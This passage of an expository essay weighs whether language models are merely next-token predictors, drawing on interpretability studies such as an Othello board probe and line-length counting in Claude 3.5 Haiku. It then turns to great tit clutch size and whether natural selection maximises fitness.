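This average cannot reach zero, because nobody can know every next word in advance. Suppose that half of all sentences beginning "The cat is on the" continue with "mat" and half with "sofa". A model that gives "mat" a probability of 0.9 and "sofa" 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20. A model that gives each of them 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, which is the lowest possible. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word comes next.

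The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is the same whether the model reached that probability by retrieving a similar sentence, using word frequencies or working something out about cats. Much of the dispute about language models is about which of these a model does.

To produce text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The starting text, or prompt, can include examples of a task. Millière and Buckner describe a prompt with a few English sentences and their French translations, then a new English sentence. The model continues the pattern with a French translation, although its parameters no longer change. Older machine-learning systems were bad at learning tasks from a few examples, and researchers had cited this as evidence that human learning involves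 more than recognising patterns.

Good prediction does not guarantee other abilities. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cites research in which language models predicted the next token of web text better than humans did, but warns that they may still plan badly. During training, a model predicts each token from the real text up to that point, not from its own earlier output. Suppose the texts describe routes through a maze with several corridors leading from the entrance. Once the text has given the first turn, the remaining steps only follow the corridor, so a model can predict most of the route without learning how to choose the first turn. An objective function can leave weaknesses like this in a trained system, and critics are right to look for them.

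### Training on ratings and on results

Millière and Buckner describe the later training on human ratings in three stages. People first rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt by criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. The developers use these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer. They then adjust the language model's parameters so that its answers get higher scores.

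Developers also train models on task success. The model attempts a maths problem with a known answer, or writes a program that a computer can test, and it gets a reward if the answer is right or the program works. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training its R1 model this way. Nobody has to rate the answers, and the reward does not depend on whether they resemble any existing text.

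After this later training, the model still gives every token a probability, but the probabilities are no longer estimates of what would come next in a document. A model trained only on documents might continue "What is the capital of Peru?" with another quiz question, because many web pages list questions one after another. A chatbot gives "Lima" a high probability because training rewarded helpful and correct answers.

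Grzankowski, writing with Stephen Downes and Patrick Forber, argues that a thing put to a new use gets a new function when its makers develop it for that use. Play-Doh was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner, but when children began to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was developed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company has hardly altered it for that purpose, so the three philosophers say it is still just a water displacer. They argue that chatbots, like Play-Doh, have a new function, because developers have gone on to train them to answer questions and give advice.

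This is a good reason not to call a chatbot just a next-token predictor, but it does little to answer the broader objection, because a critic can reply that the chatbot merely optimises several functions instead of one.

### Bender and colleagues on form and meaning

The best-known argument that language models only manipulate words comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mainly about the harm that large language models could do. It describes a language as a system of signs, each of which pairs a form, such as a written word, with a meaning. The paper argues that because a language model's training data contain only the forms, the model has no access to the meanings and can learn only how the forms combine.

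The paper then explains why the output seems meaningful anyway. When people talk, they intend to communicate something, rely on shared knowledge, and keep track of what the other person believes. Readers do much the same with a writer they have never met, forming a partial picture of that person and using it to interpret the words. They cannot easily stop doing this when a machine produced the text, so they supply some of the coherence they find. In one example, GPT-3 received a question about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and went on to produce further questions and answers, including a detailed career history of the group's leader. A reader naturally takes such a passage as the work of someone who knows the facts and wants to report them.

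Bender and colleagues argue that a language model has no intention to communicate, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind. They say it could not have acquired these because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine, without any reference to meaning. They call this a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. They also cite studies that removed accidental clues from language-comprehension tests, and take these to show that the models had been using the clues instead of understanding the text.

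If people find meaning in fluent text regardless of what produced it, fluency alone is poor evidence that a model understands anything.

The step from the training data to the absence of a world model is weaker. People wrote most of those texts about a world they knew, so the patterns in the texts carry information about that world. The sentence "Lima is the capital of Peru" is only a form, but it resembles many other sentences about Lima, Peru and capitals because of facts about South America. Knowing that a model trained on text does not settle whether it extracts this information. Bender and colleagues were also writing before chatbots trained on human ratings became common, and those ratings contain at least some information about how readers respond.

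Their conclusion is about meaning, so a critic needs a further premise to draw a conclusion about intelligence. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also distinguish the charge that language models are parrots from the charge that they merely predict words. Parrots mimic sounds without predicting words, while a system that predicts words might, at least in principle, be sensitive to their meaning.

### What training aims at and what it produces

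Chalmers (2023), *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, answers the objection that language models merely predict text by separating how a system is trained from what it does afterwards. Developers train language models to reduce their error in predicting text, but reducing that error may require processes quite different from matching strings, possibly including a model of the world. Chalmers compares this with natural selection. Organisms could also be described as only maximising fitness, but the best way of doing so turned out to involve capacities such as seeing and flying.

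Training a model to predict the next word can favour learning to add, even though addition is not part of the objective function. Suppose the training text contains many additions of two-digit numbers, such as "37 + 58 = 95", and that each answer is a single token. The answers range from 20 to 198, so there are 179 possibilities. A model that knows only this range and gives every number in it the same probability has a loss of ln 179, or 5.19, on each answer. A model that adds the numbers and gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. Memorising every sum would work as well for two-digit numbers, but it soon becomes impractical as the numbers get longer.

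Chalmers gives the example of the New York subway. A model of its stations and lines would help a great deal in predicting what people say about it. He concludes that optimising prediction well enough, over a broad enough range of text, ought to lead to robust models of the world.

Whether training produces a world model depends a lot on how good the predictions have to be. Training stops well short of the lowest possible loss, and a shortcut that works for common sentences about the subway may lower the loss almost as much as a real internal map of it. Chalmers accepts this and treats whether current systems have world models as an empirical question. He described the world models of 2023 systems as often fragile, because the systems confabulated and contradicted themselves. His argument therefore shows that being trained to predict doesn't mean a system only predicts, but it leaves open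 what any particular model has learned.

The blogger Scott Alexander developed the same idea in his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that critics confuse different levels of optimisation and description, and that each level has a counterpart in humans.

| Level | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer optimisation | Evolution, for survival and reproduction | Companies, for profit |
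| Learning | Predicting the next sensory input | Predicting the next token |
| What learning produces | Knowledge of the world and methods such as carrying the one | Probably a world model and ordinary methods |
| Low-level workings | Patterns of activity in neurons | Geometrical operations on numbers |

Alexander argues that "next-token predictor" describes only how a language model learns, and that people are predictors in that sense too. His claim about people relies on predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain learns by predicting its sensory input. A person doing a sum is not thinking about what they will sense next, and he argues that a language model doing a sum is not thinking about which token is likely to come next.

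Alexander's most vivid comparison is with evolution. Selection for reproduction shaped the human brain, but nobody concludes that a mathematician is just trying to reproduce. He admits that the comparison is slightly off because it mixes two levels. Evolution, the outer process in humans, corresponds to the company that designs the model, while next-token prediction corresponds to learning during a person's life. He keeps the evolutionary version because he thinks his opponents are more likely to accept that evolution shaped people than that people are predictors.

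The admission affects the parity reply more than the distinction between objective and process. Either comparison, with evolution or with predictive coding, can illustrate that a process differs from what it was optimised for. But the claim that humans and language models learn in nearly the same way requires predictive coding to be true, and pointing to evolution cannot establish that claim.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber give a reason to compare learning directly with natural selection. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, a response that succeeds gains weight, so the system chooses it more often. If we treat the weights as shares of a population and the rewards as fitness, the same model describes how successful types spread by natural selection. Next-token training, however, adjusts the parameters to make the token that comes next in the text more probable, rather than trying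 out responses and reinforcing the successful ones. The comparison is a better fit for later training on ratings and results.

The weakest part of Alexander's argument is the third row of the table, where he infers from the way models are made that they probably contain world models much like ours. The distinction he relies on also counts against this inference. If we cannot infer from the objective that a model only matches strings, we cannot infer from it that the model thinks normally either.

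### When a mechanical explanation leaves no room for a mental one

Critics can still argue that what we know about training makes talk of reasoning or understanding unnecessary. Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street examine this argument in *Deflating Deflationism*. They distinguish arguments that a mental explanation is unnecessary (superfluity arguments) from arguments that it is impossible (exclusion arguments).

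Someone arguing from superfluity might say that next-token prediction fully explains a model's apparent assertions, so we need not suppose that the model has beliefs. Bender and colleagues argue from exclusion. If understanding requires a history of communicating with others, and the model has none, then understanding cannot explain the model's coherent text.

A superfluity argument must meet two conditions. The first, which the four philosophers call Competition, is that accepting the mechanical explanation requires rejecting the mental one. Often it does not. We can explain why a woman reached for a glass by describing her neurons or by saying that she was thirsty, and most people accept both explanations. A critic who says that a language model is multiplying matrices and therefore not reasoning has to explain why the two explanations conflict for the model but not for the woman, or else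 the same argument counts against human minds.

Predicting the next token includes many different tasks, although it sounds like a single simple one. For example, completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be treated as an exercise in logic. A model might fail to learn logic from such examples, but being trained on them is no reason to think it failed.

The second condition, Better Explanation, applies only if the explanations compete, and it requires the mechanical one to be better overall. Critics usually argue that the mechanical explanation is simpler because it assumes no mental states. But simplicity decides the matter only when the explanations are otherwise equally good, and mechanical ones tend to be uninformative. In the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and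 the child has to say where Sally will look. If a model passes because it can represent what others believe, we can predict that it will pass quite different tests of the same ability, whereas "it predicts tokens" is compatible with any result on those tests.

The statement that a model predicts tokens is uninformative on its own, but more specific claims about training do yield predictions. In 2023 Tom McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict likely text should do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely string of words. They found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The cipher was the same in both cases, so the training objective helps to explain the errors. The results suggest that GPT-4 had some ability to decode, but that its training had mixed this ability with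 a bias towards familiar text.

*Deflating Deflationism* concedes that superfluity arguments have force against one kind of evidence, a model's reports that it has conscious experiences. Training on human descriptions of experience plausibly explains these reports completely. A model could produce them whether or not it had any experiences, so the explanation from training competes with the explanation that the model has experiences. Training on examples can also explain how a model came to add numbers correctly, but a model that gets new sums right must still have some way of getting them right. The concession therefore matters a great deal for consciousness and much less for intelligence.

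Exclusion arguments are hard to complete because cognitive science has rarely settled which history an ability requires, and because it is hard to show that a model lacks what that history was supposed to provide. Bender and colleagues say that a language model has no model of its reader. The four philosophers reply that it may well acquire one during training on human ratings, where the reward comes from an estimate of what people prefer. They claim only that the critic has not ruled this out.

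Millière and Buckner's Redescription Fallacy is closely related to the Competition condition, because it treats a low-level description as if it ruled out a mental one. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber point out that critics who insist on describing only what is "really" happening should say that a language model crunches numbers and does nothing with words. Critics who call it a word predictor have already accepted that a higher-level description can be true and useful, and they need a reason to stop at that level.

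Millière and Buckner add that knowing a model's design, size, training data and objective is often not enough to determine what it can do, so researchers have to examine the trained model.

### An Othello model's board

Chalmers cites a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues that used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to his own colour. One move can change many squares, so the state of the board depends on the whole sequence of moves.

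Li's team trained a small language model on about 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares where players had placed discs, and the model's task was to predict the next square. The team did not give it the rules or a description of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move about 0.01% of the time.

The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out the contents of each square from the language model's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of them when applied to a model with random parameters, so its accuracy depended partly on the language model's training. When the researchers altered the internal activity to correspond to a different board, the model's predictions generally changed to moves that were legal on that board.

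This last test is the most important, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. Changing the network's internal board changed the moves it predicted. This result counts against the claim that a next-token predictor can have no model of anything beyond its sequences. It does not show that a chatbot has a similar model of the world, since Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, and random games cover it far more evenly than text covers the world.

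### How Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of line length

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026, first published October 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial language models. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width, and the line breaks are tokens that the model has to predict. The model receives only a list of numbers standing for tokens, with no layout, so it can't see when a line is nearly full, as a person can, and has to keep track of how many characters the line contains.

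The researchers removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and rewrapped it at maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

In one example, lines are limited to 50 characters, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46 characters.

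The researchers found that the model represents the number of characters in the line as a position along a twisting curve. The curve lies mostly within six dimensions of the model's internal activity, which account for 95% of the variation between the average patterns for different counts. They also found ten features, or recurring patterns of activity, that each respond to a range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 characters. They compare these features to place cells, neurons in mammals that respond when the animal is in a particular location.

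The model calculates how much room is left by comparing this curve with a similar one for the line width. Components called attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, in effect rotate one curve against the other. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how rotation can replace subtraction. Each number is represented by an arrow that points 2° further round for every character, so a count of 42 points at 84° and a width of 50 points at 100°. If a head turns every count arrow by 16°, the two arrows line up exactly when 8 characters remain, whatever the line width.

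One head is not enough, however, because it responds only to how closely the arrows line up, and they are 6° apart both with 5 characters left and with 11, though in opposite directions. A second head that turns the count arrows by 24° leaves the arrows 14° apart in the first case and 2° apart in the second, so its response differs between the two cases. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise combines several heads with different offsets. It then compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to produce.

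To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers erased the part of the model's activity that contains the curve. This greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In the aluminum example, they also replaced the pattern for the true count with one for another count, which changed the model's prediction of a line break. They also found strings of characters that disrupt the counting mechanism, which they call "visual illusions".

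Alexander uses this study to argue that even a plain case of next-token prediction need not involve looking up how often one token follows another. He is right about this case, because the model calculates a quantity that appears nowhere in its input and uses it to decide whether a word will fit. "Stitching together sequences" describes that process poorly. The study will not persuade someone who thinks that no calculation could amount to intelligence, because rotating curves is also calculation. Counting characters is a modest ability, and success at it is little evidence that the model understands an argument.

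### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The strongest evidence on the critic's side comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They asked whether a model that predicts well has learned the laws behind what it predicts. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also accounts for much else. Newton's law of gravitation is

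F = G × m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers simulated planets orbiting their suns and turned the positions into sequences of tokens. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million of these sequences, or 20 billion tokens in all. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

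They then gave the model a little further training on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. This should have been easy if the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance, but its predictions were poor. The researchers also searched for the formula that best matched its predictions in five different samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which makes no physical sense. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

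The comparison is a little unfair to the orbit model. The force depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path round a heavy sun, so the sequences contained very little information about that mass. This cannot explain the whole failure, though, because distance is missing from three of the five formulas, and the model had the positions needed to calculate it.

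*Deflating Deflationism* warns against concluding too quickly from a failure that a model lacks an ability. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", partly because they receive tokens rather than letters. Vafa and colleagues have better evidence than a single failed question, because they also trained the model on 100 small tasks based on the masses, relative positions and velocities of the planets. It often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones. They conclude that it relies on separate rules of thumb for different tasks. A critic can fairly cite this as a case of nearly perfect prediction without the general law.

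The result's implications for intelligence are less clear. Kepler was intelligent and did not know Newton's law either, though he found a few compact laws that hold for every planet, whereas the model behaved as if gravity differed from one sample to the next. Optimisation in general may not be at fault either. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work by Pablo Lemos and colleagues, who recovered Newton's law from a different kind of neural network trained on orbits, after adapting its design to the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, says the reason for the original model's failure is still unclear.

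Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello. They assigned each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, gave models a small amount of further training on labelled games, and examined their labels for other games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a model that works from the board should give both sequences the same label. On this measure, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.703 after learning to predict Othello moves and 0.708 without that training, so the training had not helped. The other four kinds of network improved with training, but all five became worse at a second test, which measures whether a model distinguishes between different boards.

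Li's team found that a model used information about the board to predict moves. Vafa's results do not contradict this, because his team tested whether models would rely on the board when learning something new. A further test suggests why they often did not. When the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction, so next-token training did little to make the model distinguish them. The training objective affected which facts about the board the model learned to use, but it did not reduce the model to stitching sequences together.

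## Clutch size in great tits and whether natural selection optimises organisms

Like the parity reply, Chalmers and Alexander's comparisons with evolution treat natural selection as optimising organisms for fitness. Biologists disagree about whether it does. Some of the best evidence on this question comes from counting the eggs in birds' nests.

### Lack's hypothesis

A clutch is the set of eggs a bird lays for one brood. In the 1940s many biologists believed that clutch size had evolved to keep a species going without exhausting its food supply. The ornithologist David Lack disagreed because he expected selection among individuals to outweigh selection among populations (reviewed in Godfray, Partridge and Harvey 1991, *Clutch Size*). If birds with a particular clutch size leave more surviving young than others, and the young inherit that clutch size, it becomes more common, even if smaller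 broods would suit the population better. Lack therefore proposed that birds lay the number of eggs that yields the most surviving young.

That number has a limit because parents can bring only so much food, so each chick in a larger brood gets less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chick in a brood of n survives with probability 0.20 − 0.01n. The expected number of survivors is then

S(n) = n × (0.20 − 0.01n).

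Clutches of 8 and 12 eggs each give 0.96 survivors, and a clutch of 10 gives 1.00, so Lack's hypothesis predicts 10 eggs.

In 1966 the evolutionary theorist George Williams pointed out that a bird worn out by one brood may not live to raise another. If raising each chick reduces the parent's surviving young in later years by 0.04, the quantity to maximise is S(n) − 0.04n, which is highest at 8 eggs. The predicted clutch size therefore depends on which quantity the birds are assumed to maximise. The bird does not have to work anything out in either case, since it may inherit a tendency to lay about that many eggs.

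### The great tits of Wytham Wood

Researchers have monitored great tits, a common European songbird, in Wytham Wood near Oxford since 1947. Boyce and Perrins (1987), in *Optimizing Great Tit Clutch Size in a Fluctuating Environment*, reported that clutches averaged 8.53 eggs, although the most productive clutch size was 12, the size Lack's hypothesis predicts. According to McGraw Hill's *Why Do Tropical Songbirds Lay Fewer Eggs?*, a textbook account, the study covered 4,489 nests, and the researchers had added or removed young in 603 of them.

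Boyce and Perrins considered several explanations, including Williams's cost of reproduction. Another was the "cliff-edge" effect, which can arise when birds do not control their clutch size exactly. If broods of 12 did best but broods of 13 usually starved, birds that tended to lay 12 would sometimes lay 13 and usually lose the whole brood. Birds that tended to lay fewer would then do better over many nests.

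The third explanation, which gives the paper its title, is that conditions vary from year to year. McGraw Hill reports that harsh years reduced the survival of young in large broods more than in small ones, and that Boyce thought this contributed at least as much to the gap as the cost of reproduction did.

An example with invented numbers shows why bad years matter so much. Two types of bird breed once and die, and good and bad years alternate. The large-clutch type leaves 3 surviving daughters in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one, an average of 1.75. The small-clutch type leaves 2 and 1.2, an average of 1.6. But growth compounds across generations, so after one good year and one bad year, the large-clutch type has multiplied by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the small-clutch type by 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. The type with the higher geometric mean wins. Here that mean is the square root of each product, which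 is 1.22 for large clutches and 1.55 for small ones.

Godfray and colleagues agree that this can explain the gap in the great tit data, but they warn that biologists had hardly explored how to define fitness for animals that breed over several years in a changing environment. They also describe a dispute over another explanation, that each bird lays the number of eggs that suits its own condition. A strong bird might do best with 12 eggs and a weak one with 7, so the average could be well below 12 even if every bird laid its own best number. Two teams analysed the same great tit data with different statistical methods, and only one found this pattern.

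More recent research has weakened the case for the cost of reproduction. In *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis*, Winder, Simons and Burke (2025) combined 58 estimates from experiments on brood size with 20 from observations of natural clutches. Parents with added chicks survived slightly less well, but birds that naturally laid larger clutches survived better. The researchers calculated that the cost to parents' survival is too small to explain clutch size within a species, and that birds appear to lay fewer eggs than would maximise their fitness. This interpretation assumes that other costs of reproduction matter less than survival.

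The evidence about bad years is mixed. *Ecological harshness has a weak influence on reproductive trade-offs* (Bliard, Martin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,287 great tit broods from 58 years at Wytham. Mothers with heavier chicks had more young that later bred in the wood, but only in harsh conditions, and the researchers call this result somewhat uncertain. It fits the idea that underfed chicks from large broods do badly in hard years. But the relationship between brood size and chick weight hardly changed with the harshness of the season.

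*Directional Selection and Clutch Size in Birds* (1990) notes that in many populations clutch size is partly heritable and selection favours larger clutches, yet several long-term studies found no increase. Godfray and colleagues discuss one possible reason, that well-fed birds both lay more eggs and raise more young. If being well fed is not heritable, their success does not make the next generation lay more.

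### Gould and Lewontin's criticism

In a 1979 paper on "the spandrels of San Marco", the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised colleagues who divided an organism into separate traits and proposed an adaptive purpose for each. When one proposal failed, these colleagues usually tried another of the same kind, and seldom considered that the trait might be due to chance, to how the organism develops, or to selection for something else. Spandrels are the tapering spaces left where a dome rests on arches. Any dome on arches leaves them, though the mosaics in those of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that the spaces seem designed to hold them.

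Research on great tits may look like an example of this habit. When the number of young per nest failed to predict clutch size, biologists tried lifetime reproduction, then long-run growth across good and bad years. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, defends the practice. He distinguishes weak adaptationism, the view that organisms appear designed because of selection, from strong adaptationism, the view that they are entirely optimal. He considers the strong view plainly false, but still finds it useful to calculate what an optimal organism would do, because when real animals differ from the prediction, the model has usually left out something important about them. He calls the view that organisms may be maladapted "strictly correct but also completely useless" if it gives no specific predictions.

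Gardner is right that researchers can test the successive explanations, as Winder's team tested the cost to parents' survival. But he is defending a research method, and the parity reply depends on a fact about organisms. If biologists may keep changing the quantity until the observed clutch maximises it, the final match is weak evidence that birds maximise anything. One can always invent a function that fits, even for a stone. For great tits, it could give 1 to a clutch of 8 and 0 to every other clutch.

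### How selection resembles optimisation

A simple population model avoids the problem of guessing what a trait is for. Suppose that individuals reproduce without sex and that offspring belong to the same type as their parent. One individual in 100 belongs to a new type with a fitness of 1.1, and the others have a fitness of 1.0. Each generation multiplies the ratio of new to old by 1.1, so after t generations it is

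1.1^t / 99.

The two types are equally common when 1.1^t = 99, which gives t = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations.

| Generation | Share of new type | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.001 |
| 24 | 9.0% | 1.009 |
| 48 | 49.5% | 1.049 |
| 72 | 90.6% | 1.091 |
| 96 | 99.0% | 1.099 |

Mean fitness rises in every generation, much as the loss fell at every step of gradient descent in the line-fitting example. Neither process requires foresight. If a mutation later produced a type with a fitness of 1.2, that type would spread in the same way, and many such changes could together produce an eye or a wing.

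The mean rises here because each type's fitness stays the same however common it becomes. Often it does not.

### When selection lowers mean fitness

Suppose now that individuals meet in random pairs, and that each either cooperates or defects, depending on its type. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each and two defectors leave 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator none. If p is the share of cooperators, the average numbers of offspring are

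- 3p for a cooperator,
- 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p for a defector, and
- 1 + 3p − p² for the whole population.

Defectors always do better than cooperators, by 1 + p, so they spread whatever the current mixture. As they spread, the population mean falls.

| Cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | none present | 3 |
| 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
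| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 0% | none present | 1 | 1 |

Once a few defectors have appeared, selection is the only cause of change in this example, yet mean fitness ends at a third of its starting value. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), the philosopher Birch concludes from more than fifty years of such models that when fitness depends on how common the types are, mean fitness does not reliably increase and can even settle at a minimum.

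Mean fitness can also fall without any such dependence, as it does in a 1964 model by the statistician P. A. P. Moran in which two genes affect fitness. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent may harm offspring that inherit it with different ones.

### What Fisher's theorem says

People who think that selection always raises mean fitness often cite the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. According to the theorem, the increase in mean fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness, which measures how widely fitness varies because of heritable differences. A variance can't be negative, so this increase can't be either.

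For decades biologists read the theorem as a claim about the total change in mean fitness. When models showed that mean fitness could fall, many concluded that Fisher was wrong. In 1972 George Price showed that the theorem is correct but covers only part of the change. Gardner explains the difference between that part and the total with a population in which selfishness spreads, and the same difference is also visible in the numbers for cooperators and defectors.

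Start with equal shares of the two types. Cooperators leave 1.5 offspring, defectors leave 3, and the mean is 2.25. In the next generation only a third of the population cooperates. If each type still left as many offspring as before, the mean would now be

⅓ × 1.5 + ⅔ × 3 = 2.5.

The rise of 0.25 is the part that Fisher's theorem describes. Relative to the mean of 2.25, the two fitnesses are ⅔ and 4⁄3. Their variance is 1⁄9, and 0.25 is one ninth of 2.25.

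But everyone now meets fewer cooperators, so a cooperator leaves only 1 offspring and a defector 2.33, and the actual mean is 1.89. Fisher treated this second change as a deterioration of the environment, even though the environment here consists of the other members of the population.

Gardner thinks the theorem is important because it describes only part of the change in mean fitness. It isolates the advantage to individuals, which correctly predicts that defectors will spread, whereas considering the good of the population would lead us to expect the opposite. Birch denies that the theorem establishes a biologically meaningful principle of maximisation. Gardner is right about the direction of change, but the strong form of the parity reply needs a quantity that accumulates. In the example, selection contributes positively to mean fitness in every generation while defectors spread, yet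 mean fitness falls from nearly 3 to 1.

### Grafen's maximising agents

Biologists who study animal behaviour usually claim that individuals act as if trying to maximise their own fitness, and make no claim about the population's mean fitness. Birch separates these ideas by asking whose fitness selection is supposed to maximise, and whether the claim is about the direction of change or the point where change stops.

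| | Where evolution settles | Which way selection pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | Only where the mean is at a maximum | Towards a higher mean |
| Fitness of each individual | Only where every organism has the best feasible type | Towards that state |

In *Fitness Maximization*, Birch (2017) argues that none of the four claims implies any of the others. For example, a population of defectors shows that one claim can be true while another is false. Each individual is doing as well as it can, since cooperating with a defector would leave it no offspring, but the mean number of offspring is far below 3.

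Sickle-cell disease shows the reverse. One copy of the gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause serious illness. When both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children inherit no copy and a quarter inherit two. In the simplest model, mean fitness settles at the highest level that random mating allows, although many individuals do not have the fittest genotype. The theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein compared such a state to a temporary stop on a streetcar line, because a new mutation might end it by giving protection without the disease.

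In what he called the Formal Darwinism project, the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen tried to give a mathematical basis to the idea that individuals are maximising agents. He proved links between the mathematics of how gene frequencies change and the mathematics of an agent with a set of options and a quantity to maximise. For example, every organism takes its best option if and only if selection produces no change in gene frequencies and no available alternative could spread.

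These links do not show that evolution reaches such a state, and Birch concludes that they fail to justify a general principle of maximisation. The philosopher Samir Okasha similarly argues that whether organisms look well designed depends partly on which variants were available, and that proving an option was the best available does not show it was good. In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, he also argues that treating an organism as an agent makes sense only if its traits serve a single goal. Some genes break this unity, for instance by getting into more than half of a male's sperm while reducing his fertility.

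When relatives interact, the quantity has to change from an animal's own reproduction to its inclusive fitness. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring to help a full sister raise three more. A full sister has a relatedness of one half, so the effect on the animal's inclusive fitness is −1 + ½ × 3 = +0.5, and selection can favour the behaviour. Gardner restates Fisher's theorem in terms of inclusive fitness to cover such cases.

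Grafen has since defended a weaker claim. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) agree with Birch that nobody has shown that inclusive fitness is maximised in a fully general model. They argue that biologists who study social behaviour could hardly work without assuming, as an approximation, that it is. In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Birch accepts inclusive fitness as the standard for improvement when complex adaptations build up through many small changes. The remaining dispute is about when the approximation is accurate, and Birch recommends answering that for particular traits by showing that the right conditions held while they evolved.

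### Written-down objectives and fitness

AlphaGo's designers wrote down its reward for wins and losses before its self-play training began, and anyone can apply that rule to a game that nobody has played. Great tits have no written objective, and nothing in the woodland calculates a bird's fitness and then decides how many descendants it will have. Some birds leave more young than others, and biologists work out the fitness of different clutch sizes from records of those differences. Because biologists have no written rule to consult, they can still disagree, after decades of counting, about which quantity is the right measure of fitness.

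Fitness also depends on the surroundings. In nineteenth-century England, soot darkened the trees near industrial towns, so birds found pale peppered moths more easily than dark ones, and the dark form spread. When the air became cleaner, the trees became lighter, selection reversed, and the pale form recovered.

Other members of the population can have the same effect. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* recommends defining the maximisation of fitness by how well a rare new type does against the established one, so the fitness function depends on what others are doing. In a well-known case, the side-blotched lizards of California, males with orange throats take territory from blue-throated males, yellow-throated males sneak matings in orange males' territories, and blue-throated males guard their mates well against yellow ones. Each type can spread when its victims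 are common, so the mixture of types tends to cycle. If a population returns to an earlier mixture, any quantity that depends only on the mixture returns to its old value, so it cannot have risen at every step.

These differences are real but easy to exaggerate. A training program does not have to calculate its objective. In the line-fitting example, the rule for changing w used only the gradient, so a computer could follow it without calculating the loss. The target in machine learning is not always stationary either. AlphaGo's best strategy depended on the earlier versions of itself it played against, and this kind of training can cycle through the same strategies too. Still, winning counted as +1 throughout, and the engineers could check the program's progress against opponents that stayed the same. For organisms, only the description "leaves more descendants" stays constant, and the traits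 that fit it can change completely.

### Which version of the parity reply survives

The claim that evolution maximises a function, just as training does, requires a quantity that selection reliably raises. Selection does not reliably raise mean fitness, as the defectors show, and individual fitness behaves like such a quantity only under certain conditions. A critic can therefore fairly reject the parity reply in this form.

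The claim that selection for reproductive success shaped organisms requires much less. It requires only that organisms differ in heritable ways, that some of these differences affect how many offspring they leave, and that this process built up the abilities in question over many generations. The claim is compatible with a falling mean, clutches of 8.53 eggs where 12 would produce more young, and people using contraception.

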